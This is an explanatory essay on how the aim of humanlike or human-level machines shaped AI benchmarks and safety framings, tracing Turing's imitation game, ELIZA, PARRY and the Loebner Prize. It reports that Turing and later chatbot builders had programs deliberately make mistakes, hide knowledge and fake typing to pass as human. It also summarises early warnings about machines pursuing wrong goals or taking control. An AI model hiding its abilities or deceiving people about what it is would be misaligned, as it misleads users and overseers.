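# How the goal of humanlike machines shaped AI benchmarks and AI safety thinking

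## What humanlike, human-level, tool, agent and persona mean here

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines able to do what people do by thinking. Much of the field has described its aim by comparison with people since about 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in typed conversation. He called this the imitation game, and later writers call it the Turing test. Researchers went on to compare the scores of machines and people on exams, photographs and board games, and the companies that now lead the field often compare them on the jobs they can do. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines its goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare this definition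 with Google's and Microsoft's and find that people are the standard in all three.

One claim about this history is that comparing machines with humans pushed AI towards agents with personas and away from tools. Agents with personas act on their own and present themselves as somebody, while tools work out an answer and leave the action to a person. The claim matters for AI safety, the study of how AI systems could do harm and how to prevent it, because people look for different dangers in an agent than in a tool. Testing the claim requires clear definitions, since writers on AI use several of the important terms in more than one sense.

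### Resembling people and matching them

A system is humanlike if it resembles people in manner or in inner process, whatever its level of ability. It is human-level if it performs as well as people on some task or range of tasks, by whatever means. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) calls the two properties logically independent. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person but is not humanlike. A chatbot, a program that converses in text, can be humanlike in manner, with a first name, small talk and apologies for its mistakes, even if it only picks its replies from a stock list.

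"Humanlike" can describe a machine's inner process or its manner, and a machine can have one without the other. Subasioglu and Subasioglu reserve the word for inner process, meaning thinking by means comparable to ours. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, use it for manner, meaning the design choices, such as chit-chat or expressions of emotion, by which developers imitate human traits. A conversation test like Turing's measures only manner. Díaz and colleagues also distinguish humanlike design from anthropomorphism, which is attributing human traits to something that is not human. Designers can invite anthropomorphism, but people also anthropomorphize things unprompted, as when they see a sad or happy face in a car's headlights.

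The term "human-level" does not specify which human. Fletcher and Khan point out that the comparison might be with the best person at a task, a person picked at random, or an average over everyone. Researchers have to choose one of these to measure whether a system is human-level.

Researchers usually compare AI systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Standard examples in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) include ImageNet, a collection of photographs to label, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. A human baseline is the score that a group of people obtained on a benchmark. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues suggest testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same instructions and with the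 same tools as the machine, and reporting the percentage of the sample that the machine outperforms.

A machine may be at human level when compared with the general public but below it when compared with specialists. A human baseline therefore means little unless readers know who took the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how much time they had.

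Burnell and colleagues measure what a system accomplishes and deliberately ignore how it does so. Most benchmarks work this way, so a score above the human baseline is evidence that a system is human-level on those tasks, but not that it is humanlike. Such a score doesn't quite show that the system is useful, either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI systems can do and what people can rely on them to do in real tasks.

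### Tools and agents

Tool AI is a system that answers or computes on request and leaves the choice of action to a person. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose standard example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. In Karnofsky's comparison, which Gwern Branwen quotes at length in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the data. The tool then summarises that calculation for a user, while the agent carries out the action. On this account, a tool need not be any less clever than an agent.

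Some definitions of "agent" are much broader than others. The 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig counted anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes thermostats. Casper and colleagues define an agent more narrowly, as an AI that plans how to achieve goals, adapts as it works through multi-step tasks, and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or using websites, with little or no human oversight. The narrower sense is more useful for this history, so "agent" here means a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal.

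Even so, the difference between tools and agents is one of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems on their autonomy, their efficacy (how much they can change their surroundings), the complexity of their goals and their generality. A financial adviser program that can only recommend trades ranks far below one that executes them, though both may use the same analysis. The scheme doesn't require a system to have beliefs or desires like a person's. Of the seven published definitions of an agent that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare, only one, from a 2023 paper by Park and colleagues on simulated characters, includes resemblance to people.

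### Language models and personas

Most of the systems now at issue are language models, which developers build in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they repeatedly adjust the model's internal settings so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. The text includes novels, interviews and forum arguments, and predicting these well requires tracking what the people in them want, believe and would say. This stage produces a base model, which can continue almost any text in almost any voice.

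In post-training, developers shape the base model's behaviour by training it further, largely on dialogues between a user and an assistant. They reinforce the replies they prefer and discourage the others. To judge the replies, they may use human raters or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check on the answer.

Developers turn the resulting model into an agent by adding software that gives it a memory, a web browser or control of a computer and lets it plan and act repeatedly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this software scaffolding. The same model can be a tool in one product and an agent in another.

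A persona is a consistent character, with traits and a manner of speaking, that a system presents or simulates. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the word for the characters a model learns to simulate in pre-training, including real people, fictional characters and science-fiction robots. A persona can therefore be humanlike without being human. The Assistant is the persona that developers train a chat model to present to its users. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguish the Assistant from the model that produces it, much as a character in a story is distinct from its author.

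A machine can have agency, a persona, both or neither. A high-frequency trading program is an agent with no name, manner or character. It buys and sells within fractions of a second in pursuit of profit, and no person approves each order. This is because, as Branwen explains, if a human overseer accounted for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the software could make the whole system more than twice as fast. A scripted chatbot on a shop's website may have a name, manner and character, but it pursues no goal and can do little except print the next line. A route planner has neither agency nor a persona. A programming agent built on a chat model, such as Claude Code, has both. The claim about AI's history therefore needs to explain both why the field built agents and why it gave them personas.

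### Safety framings

A safety framing is a picture of what an AI system is, which determines which dangers people look for and which remedies they try. Marks and colleagues open with three pictures of a chat assistant: a shallow, rigid program that matches patterns, an alien creature with goals nobody can understand, and something like a digital human. They say the right approach to making the assistant safe differs a good deal among the three.

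Four pictures of AI could all describe the same chatbot, but each raises different concerns. Someone who pictures a rigid program will worry about inputs its developers didn't foresee, and will test it on more of them. Someone who pictures something alien will be less reassured by good behaviour in tests, since the goals behind it could be anything, and will look inside the model. Someone who pictures something like a person will ask about its character and which examples in its training data it might take after. Díaz and colleagues add a fourth picture, in which the humanlike surface is itself the hazard because it leads users to trust the output too much.

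### The claim in three links

With these terms, the claim divides into three steps, each of which could be true even if another is false. First, researchers who wanted machines to be like people, or as good as people, designed tests that compared machines with people. Second, developers built systems that did well on those tests. Third, those systems shaped the questions that safety researchers studied.

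The best evidence that the goal of matching people shaped AI benchmarks would be test designers writing that they compared machines with people for that reason, when other measures were available. One alternative came from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed in 2007 to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. As Fletcher and Khan stress, human likeness plays no part in that definition. The link would look weak if designers mostly picked tasks for other reasons and added a human score afterwards to give readers a sense of scale. A researcher who wants a humanlike machine also has reason to test its conversation, while one who wants a human-level machine can ignore its manner and count correct answers, so evidence about one goal does not automatically apply to the other.

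The better-documented part of the second link is that measures can influence methods. Koch and Peterson, whose argument appears in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), observe that several once-prominent approaches to machine learning faded quickly after the boom in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, around 2014. They attribute this partly to benchmarks that rewarded accuracy above all, which deep learning could reliably deliver with larger networks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) relays the more general point that a single dominant benchmark favours methods that already suit its peculiarities.

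Deep learning, however, can power a tool as easily as an agent, and a multiple-choice exam like MMLU requires neither a persona nor a string of actions. The claim needs evidence that common measures favoured agents or personas over equally able tools, and that developers changed what they built as a result. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument, that benchmarks comparing a machine working alone with a person working alone steer developers towards replacing people. They cite a study by Bansal and colleagues in which making a model more accurate on its own could lower the performance of a human-model team, because people found the more complex model harder to predict. If that is common, ranking systems by their solo scores will select different systems from ranking them by how much they help people.

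Systems that came before the tests that supposedly prompted them would be evidence against the second link. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes AI research as a closed cycle in which the people who decide how to evaluate systems also build them. In that case, a company might decide to make an agent and then promote a benchmark for agents, so the benchmark would be a result of that decision rather than its cause.

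Much of the evidence on the third link comes from dates. A safety question supports the link if it arose after the kind of system it concerns and fits that system's particular features. In 2026, for example, Casper and colleagues added a companion report on the risks of agents, explaining that agents had become a major focus of the industry over the previous year. The case for the link is weaker when the question is older than the system. Karnofsky was already arguing about agents when the software he could point to was Google Maps, Siri and the quiz-playing program Watson. Safety researchers' ideas may also have influenced what developers built, in which case the order of the last two steps is wrong.

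Four rival explanations could account for some of the same outcome without the humanlike goal:

- **The rational-agent definition.** Textbooks, Russell and Norvig's above all, taught students that AI is the design of agents that act well in pursuit of goals, whether or not they resemble people.
- **Training on human text.** A model that learns to predict what people write may come out humanlike without anyone's intending it, and Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes humanlike behaviour as what "appears to be the default".
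- **Commercial demand.** Customers want to be at their destination and not merely to have good directions to it, as Branwen argues, so sellers of agents will tend to beat sellers of tools.
- **The low cost of comparing a machine with a person.** Researchers can reuse a fixed set of questions and a recorded human score for every new system, whereas a test of people and machines working together, as Kulveit and colleagues concede, requires them to recruit participants, obtain ethical approval and wait.

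## Turing's imitation game, the Dartmouth programme and the first chatbots, 1948–1973

Turing closed his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* with a chess experiment that Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, identifies as an early, restricted form of the imitation game. A weak player plays against an opponent in another room, who is either a second weak player or an assistant acting as a machine by following written instructions for choosing moves. Turing had tried a version of the experiment, and thought the first player might find it quite hard to tell which opponent he had.

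### The game of 1950

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, extended the game to conversation and proposed it as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to be worth discussing. An interrogator in a separate room has to work out which of two players is a man and which is a woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. They all type their messages, ideally over a teleprinter, so that nobody's voice gives them away. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

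Turing used a text link to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. He saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial flesh, and he didn't want to penalise it for failing to shine in beauty competitions.

Later in the paper, Turing has the machine play against a man, and most readers have taken the game to be about telling a machine from a person. Kenneth Colby, an American psychiatrist who ran tests of this kind in the early 1970s, thought Turing had described two games and caused some of the confusion himself. In the first, as Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974) reconstructs it, the interrogator tries to pick out the woman and presumably doesn't know that a machine is playing. In the second, the interrogator looks for the machine. The second game is much harder for the machine, because an interrogator who suspects one can ask questions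 designed to expose it.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer storing around a billion binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He still expected interrogators to do somewhat better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats this forecast as separate from the test, since anyone running the game could change the five minutes or the 70%. But organisers of later contests often treated the forecast as a pass mark.

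### Hiding an ability

Turing gave a few sample questions and answers. In one, the interrogator asks the player to add 34957 to 70764. The player pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. People make this mistake when they forget to carry the 1 from the tens column into the hundreds.

Turing did not comment on the mistake or say whether the player was the machine. But in answering the objection that an interrogator could unmask a machine by its accuracy at arithmetic, he wrote that a machine programmed for the game "would deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". The same reasoning explains the pause, since a computer needs far less than 30 seconds for such a sum. A machine would do worse at the game if it showed how quickly and accurately it could add.

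The imitation game measures how humanlike a machine's manner is, so an ability can count against the machine that has it. Turing noted that a man pretending to be a machine would also do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Machines, likewise, might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what people do. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble us if a machine does manage to play well. This is a fair defence of the game as evidence of intelligence, since a win can be evidence even if an intelligent machine could lose. It is a weaker defence of the game as a goal, because it gives engineers a reason to build in pauses and wrong sums.

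### A research goal or a thought experiment?

Readers disagree about whether Turing's 1950 paper was setting engineers a target. Much of the paper suggests that it wasn't. Turing sets aside the idea of trying the experiment at once with existing computers, because his question is whether there are *imaginable* computers that would do well. Robin Gandy, Turing's student and friend, remembered that Turing wrote the paper quickly and for fun, to persuade people. Copeland quotes Gandy's recollection that Turing read passages aloud "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle".

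The last part of the paper, however, considers how to build a machine that could do well in the imitation game. Turing estimated that it would need about a billion digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. He found that too slow and proposed writing a simpler program, resembling a child's mind, and educating it, partly with signals that would act as rewards and punishments. He had already tried this on a small scale, but thought his teaching method too unorthodox for the attempt to count as a success. He added that learnt processes never give a completely certain result, which suggests that an educated machine might make human-looking mistakes without being programmed to make them.

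Perhaps the most likely reading is that Turing used the game to win an argument and then became interested in how to build a player. Even so, the paper ends by weighing two places to start, chess and teaching a machine to understand and speak English, and Turing advises that "both approaches should be tried".

Some philosophers objected to the game as a measure of intelligence. In 1964, Keith Gunderson argued that winning at imitation is just one of the things an intelligent being can do, and compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner all-purpose when it only sucks up dust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry offers the good reply that sustained conversation draws on memory, arithmetic, knowledge of politics and much else. This reply works less well for the addition problem, where the player does better by seeming bad at addition.

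### Simulation as a method

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) introduced the name "artificial intelligence" in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which requested funding to bring ten researchers together for two months in the summer of 1956. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, improve themselves, and solve problems that only people could then solve.

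The Dartmouth proposal uses people as the standard in much of its plan, but it includes no imitation game or other test against a person. Its seven topics include networks of artificial neurons, the role of randomness in creativity, and a theory of how much calculation a problem requires, which calls for a measure of efficiency unrelated to people. The Dartmouth group mostly took from human beings a list of abilities and some guesses about how those abilities work, such as the speculation that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules.

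Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who came to Dartmouth that summer, made the comparison with people much stricter. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, compared its current position with its goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If it couldn't apply that operation yet, it made applying it a subgoal and repeated the process.

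Newell and Simon offered this program as a theory of how people think. To test it, they gave a student a logic problem, asked him to think aloud while he solved it, and recorded what he said. They then compared the transcript with a printout of the program's steps on the same problem. Matching steps were some evidence that the student was reasoning as the program did, while differences showed where the theory needed revision.

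A program judged by how closely its inner process resembled a person's could fail by being too good at the task. Within a few years of the Logic Theorist, the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all of the same theorems and many more in minutes, using systematic procedures that no person would have the patience to follow. Wang's program was better for producing proofs but of little use to a psychologist. Newell and Simon had a scientific reason to compare machines with people, which was different from Turing's reason. Turing cared about the typed answers and allowed any method of producing them.

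### ELIZA

ELIZA, the first well-known program to hold a conversation, contained no theory of thought. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot*. He named it after the flower seller in Shaw's *Pygmalion* who learns to talk like a duchess. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains that the program looks for a keyword in what the user types, cuts the sentence into pieces around it, and puts some of the pieces into a stock phrase.

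One of Weizenbaum's examples is the sentence "You are very helpful". ELIZA handles it as follows:

1. **Keyword.** The program scans the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in its dictionary. It finds the keyword "you". During the scan it also swaps "you" for "I", so the text is now "I are very helpful".
2. **Decomposition.** The keyword has a list of templates for cutting up sentences. The first fits only text containing "I remind you of", so it fails. The second fits any text containing "I are". It yields four parts: nothing (the space before "I"), "I", "are", and "very helpful".
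3. **Reassembly.** That template has its own list of stock phrases. The first one is "What makes you think I am", followed by the fourth part, so ELIZA prints "What makes you think I am very helpful". It then marks the phrase as used, and takes the next one on the list when the template next fits.

ELIZA's rules don't depend on the meaning of "very helpful" and would work equally well on "very purple". When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints a remark such as "Please go on", or brings back something the user typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program was reusing a stored sentence that contained the word "my", though the reply looks like insight. The largest dictionary anyone had tried by then contained about 50 keywords.

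Weizenbaum's best-known script made ELIZA respond roughly like a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who turned patients' statements back to them. He chose this persona because a therapist is one of the few people who can take part in a conversation while seeming to know almost nothing about the world. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and he replies "Tell me about boats", you assume that he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum noted that this assumption comes from the speaker, as do the background knowledge and reasoning ability that the speaker attributes to the partner.

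Weizenbaum reported that some people were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, and he called this a striking form of Turing's test. This was a much easier test than Turing's, since the users weren't comparing the program with a person or trying to catch it out. He had written the paper partly to spoil the illusion by showing how simple the program was. He also saw "a certain danger" in how easily a program like ELIZA could seem to have judgement that deserved trust, because people were beginning to base important decisions on computer output.

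Weizenbaum's alarm grew over the following decade. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, exchanged only a few messages with it before asking him to leave the room. Other users objected to his plan to record their conversations with the program because they considered them private. He was also shocked that some psychiatrists, including Colby, hoped to develop programs like ELIZA into a nearly automatic form of therapy. Later writers used the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its words seem apt.

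In 1966, Weizenbaum identified a conflict between imitation and usefulness. He wrote that one of ELIZA's main objectives was to conceal its lack of understanding, but that a program people could use to get information would have to reveal its misunderstandings so that they could correct them. He also doubted that keeping a conversation going was much of a test of understanding. He thought every teacher should know that the way to check understanding is to see whether pupils can draw valid conclusions from what they are told.

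### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Colby's own program, PARRY, simulated a paranoid patient. In one transcript it gives its name as Harold Smith and complains of crooked gambling at a racetrack. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients…* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) explains that PARRY is more complex internally than ELIZA, with three variables labelled fear, anger and mistrust. The program searches each message for signs of malevolence. Insults raise anger, threats raise fear, and both raise mistrust, while friendly or neutral messages lower all three. PARRY then picks a ready-made reply to suit the topic and the levels of the variables. Like Newell and Simon, Colby and Hilf meant their program to explain a mental process, and they wanted to check it against people.

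Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by teletype, without knowing that either was a program. Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one interview in each pair was with a computer model, and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right, or 51%. They also tried 100 computer scientists, in case psychiatrists were simply bad at recognising programs. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right, or 48%. (History of Information gives the 48% to a group of 33 psychiatrists, but that group had only rated transcripts for signs of paranoia.)

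Both results are close to guessing, but they are weaker evidence than they look because the judges couldn't question the program. Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if experts in both fields did the interviewing themselves. The samples were also so small that the true success rate among psychiatrists could have been as high as 66%. PARRY also had help from an assistant who, according to *Validation*, corrected the interviewers' spelling before their messages reached the program.

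The most damaging evidence against the test came from Colby's own follow-up. He built a version of PARRY that chose its replies at random and sent its transcripts to psychiatrists in the same way. Of the 69 who replied, 34 (49%) identified the program correctly. Colby concluded that when a poor model passes a test, the test is probably weak.

PARRY's paranoid persona helps to explain how random replies could pass. When one interviewer asked PARRY whether it had been trying to avoid the underworld, it answered that nobody has any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed that this didn't follow, but suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly, treating the program's failure as a possible symptom. ELIZA's therapist and PARRY's paranoiac both give the other person a reason to excuse a bad answer. This partly supports the claim that tests of humanlikeness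 favoured personas, although Weizenbaum chose his persona to get round ELIZA's lack of knowledge and Colby was studying paranoia anyway.

Colby then asked another 400 psychiatrists for ratings on twelve scales, such as anger, delusions and failure to understand language. These ratings did separate PARRY from the patients. They also showed which parts of the program to improve, which a simple verdict of man or machine could not do. He thought that having many experts question the program directly would take too much effort for what he would learn.

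### Machines as partners and clerks

Other researchers in the same years wanted computers to help people think better, and saw no reason for the computers to resemble people. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a close partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work in between. He had recorded how he spent his working hours in 1957, and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of measurements to a common form, and then needed only a few seconds to see what they meant. He acknowledged that he was the study's only subject, but it gave him a clear idea of what to hand over to a machine.

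Licklider wanted to combine people and computers because they have different strengths. People are flexible and can cope with the unexpected, while computers are fast and accurate but bound by their programs. A computer that imitated a person by pausing for 30 seconds and failing to carry the 1 would be no use to him.

Licklider did not think the artificial intelligence researchers were wrong, however. He noted that a program for proving geometry theorems already worked at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar errors, an early and informal human baseline. He was willing to concede that machines alone would eventually dominate thinking. He favored augmentation partly because he expected a long interim before then in which people and computers would do the best work together. An Air Force study had estimated that machines would be capable of militarily significant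 thinking by 1980. He reckoned that this left about 15 years for the partnership, though he allowed that it might be 10 or 500.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, treated augmenting human intellect as a permanent aim. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defined this as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. His main illustration is an architect who designs a building on a large screen with the help of a computer, which Engelbart calls a "clerk" but otherwise gives no persona. When the architect enters the thickness of a wall, the clerk redraws the scene. It also calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Because the architect makes every decision, the clerk is a tool in the sense that Karnofsky would later give the word.

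Engelbart wanted to improve a whole system, made up of a trained person and their equipment, language and methods of working. This makes augmentation hard to score. To learn whether a new display helps architects, you have to train some architects to use it and then watch them design buildings, whereas Turing's game needs only a conversation and a verdict. Funders in the 1960s don't seem to have preferred the goal that was easier to judge. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which Licklider joined in 1962, paid for Engelbart's laboratory as well as for much of artificial intelligence. ELIZA ran on a time-sharing computer at MIT, a machine that served many users at once, which was just the kind of system Licklider had called for. At this stage a researcher could work towards either goal without giving up the other.

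### Early warnings

In the 1950 paper, Turing made light of the fear that thinking machines would be too dreadful to contemplate. He thought people who felt this way needed consolation more than refutation, and suggested they look for it in the transmigration of souls. He was more direct in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a lecture to a society in Manchester. He suggested that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip us, and that they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Information Age's *Alan Turing’s nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence* quotes his prediction that at some stage we should have to "expect the machines to take control".

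Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in a 1960 article in *Science* that a machine might pursue the wrong goal. He considered machines that learn to play games, some of which could already beat their programmers. Such a machine pursues whatever its makers have defined as winning. If they taught one to fight a war and scored it on points, it might win on points while sacrificing everything they cared about. If it acted too fast for anyone to intervene, they would have to be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they had given it was the one they really wanted. His argument doesn't require the machine to have a human manner, or to match people at anything beyond the task. He made it decades before developers gave language models web browsers, so concern about agents with the wrong goal did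 not originate with those later systems.

I. J. Good, a British stationician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, returned to the human standard. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument depends on this comparison with people. Designing machines is one of their intellectual activities, so a machine that surpasses them at all such activities can also design better machines than they can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

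## The Loebner Prize and the case against the Turing test, 1991–2014

Colby tested PARRY privately, on specialists. The first public contest modelled on Turing's game took place at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. Hugh Loebner, who manufactured theatre equipment in New York, offered $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test. He also insisted on holding a contest every year and giving a smaller prize to the best entry, even if no program came close to passing.

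### The contest of 1991

The organising committee, whose members included Weizenbaum, knew that no program of the time could pass. Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist and one of the contest's referees, explains in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that the committee therefore added two rules to give the machines a chance. Each participant, human or machine, discussed a single topic announced in advance, and the judges had to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile".

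Ten judges recruited through a newspaper advertisement typed messages to six programs and two people. The committee had wanted four people, but some of the rented computers failed. It also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven to meet press deadlines. The programs' topics included dry martinis, unhappy relationships and second-grade school life. The two people chose Shakespeare and women's clothing.

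Each judge ranked the eight participants from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. The program with the best average rank won $1,500. On average, both people ranked above all six programs. But five of the ten judges put the winner, a program by Joseph Weintraub, on the human side of the line. Colby's entry fooled two judges and a simulated seven-year-old fooled one, so the judges mistook a program for a person in 8 of 60 verdicts. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, the Shakespeare enthusiast, for a machine. At least one thought no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

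The scoring may have slightly overstated how well the programs did. The committee had told the judges to expect at least two people, and there were exactly two. A judge who mistook one of them for a machine therefore had to count some machine as a person. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that the instruction could have forced only two of the mistakes.

Weintraub's program used much the same methods as ELIZA and sometimes swapped pronouns wrongly. Its best trick was its topic, "whimsical conversation", which is a style rather than a subject, so replies that made no sense could pass as whimsy. Shieber called this "PARRY's finesse", because PARRY's paranoid persona had excused its failures in the same way.

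After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later. Shieber pointed out that the rule against trickery forbade this. Weintraub then suggested asking the same question several times, which the rule also forbade.

### Bigger springs

Shieber argued that a prize can speed up a technology if it has a clear purpose and sets a task just beyond what engineers can do. His example was the Kremer prize, which a British industrialist offered in 1959 for a human-powered aircraft that could fly a half-mile figure of eight. A team won it in 1977 with the *Gossamer Condor*. The Turing test was much too far beyond the programs of 1991 for a prize to work this way.

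To show what happens when the task is too hard, Shieber imagined a prize for human-powered flight, set up in 1492, that had to be awarded every year. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first contest. Nobody can invent the aerofoil in a year, so the next year's contestants all build bigger springs. After 25 years, the head of the committee announces that human-powered flight has made little progress, much as Epstein had said of AI since ELIZA. Leonardo da Vinci has spent those years studying anatomy and the flight of birds, which will matter in the long run but wouldn't help anyone win the next contest. In the 1992 Loebner contest, Weintraub won again with the same strategy, this time under the topic "men vs. women".

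Restricting the topic didn't make the task feasible, because people can ask almost anything about almost any topic. The referees tried to settle which questions about Washington, DC, would count as natural, and considered one about the number of marmosets in its zoo. Shieber thought restricting the task made more sense, for example to answering questions from a database, but he saw problems there too. At the Message Understanding Conferences, where a Pentagon agency tested programs that extracted information from text, entrants had been moving towards simpler tricks such as spotting keywords. He proposed awarding the prize money for important discoveries instead, as the Nobel committees do, with experts judging the merit of the work.

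The contestants' accounts mostly support Shieber's criticism. In *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, Hutchens (1996) describes writing HeX, which won the 1996 prize, in a month to demonstrate the futility of the contest. Hutchens studied transcripts of earlier contests and concluded that the surest sign of a program was its tendency to repeat itself word for word. HeX therefore kept a large stock of replies and tried not to use any twice. It had jokes for trick questions and, as a last resort, complaints about the judge's grammar. The judges could watch each message appear as the participant typed it, so Hutchens also had to simulate typing speed, pauses for thought and typing errors.

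Hutchens also discusses Thomas Whalen, who developed systems that answered questions about a particular subject. Whalen won in 1994, when the committee still restricted the topics. For the unrestricted contest of 1995, he gave his program a persona with good reasons for knowing very little. The persona was a barely literate cleaner who missed prime-time television because he worked nights, and who was afraid of losing his job over a stolen radio. Whalen lost to Weintraub's program. He thought this was because he refused to use irrelevant replies, which the judges tolerated better than "I don't know". Weizenbaum had written in 1966 that a program people could rely on for information would have to reveal its misunderstandings, but in the Loebner contest admitting ignorance made a program less likely to win.

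Knowing too much was still a handicap two decades later. Steve Worswick's chatbot Mitsuku won the prize five times between 2013 and 2019, and he told Bawagan (2021), a writer for *Physics World*, that he had to "dumb down" his entry every year. If a judge asked for the population of Norway, giving the exact figure would reveal that Mitsuku was a program, so Worswick would have it pause, make some typing errors and guess that the number was below 10 million.

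### Hayes and Ford's objections

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford extended the criticism from the Loebner Prize to the Turing test itself. They argued that the test had helped to get AI started but had become a burden to it.

Hayes and Ford begin with a rule psychology students learn early: never design an experiment that succeeds by detecting nothing. If a judge finds no difference between a machine and a person, the machine may be as intelligent as the person, or the judge may have asked the wrong questions. Hayes and Ford illustrate this with the version of the game in which the judge tries to identify a woman. Research had found that American women used a wider range of colour words than men, so a well-informed judge might look for "crimson", and a good player would have to know to use it. There could be any number of such clues,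 and researchers would keep finding more.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the point of using ordinary judges is to keep out clues unrelated to intelligence. This is a good reply, and enough games with ordinary judges could also show whether a machine meets a fixed threshold, such as the 70% in Turing's forecast. But ordinary judges' sense of what is humanlike changes over time. Some people in the 1960s found ELIZA's conversation quite humanlike, whereas judges at the Loebner contest recognised many programs at once because they resembled ELIZA.

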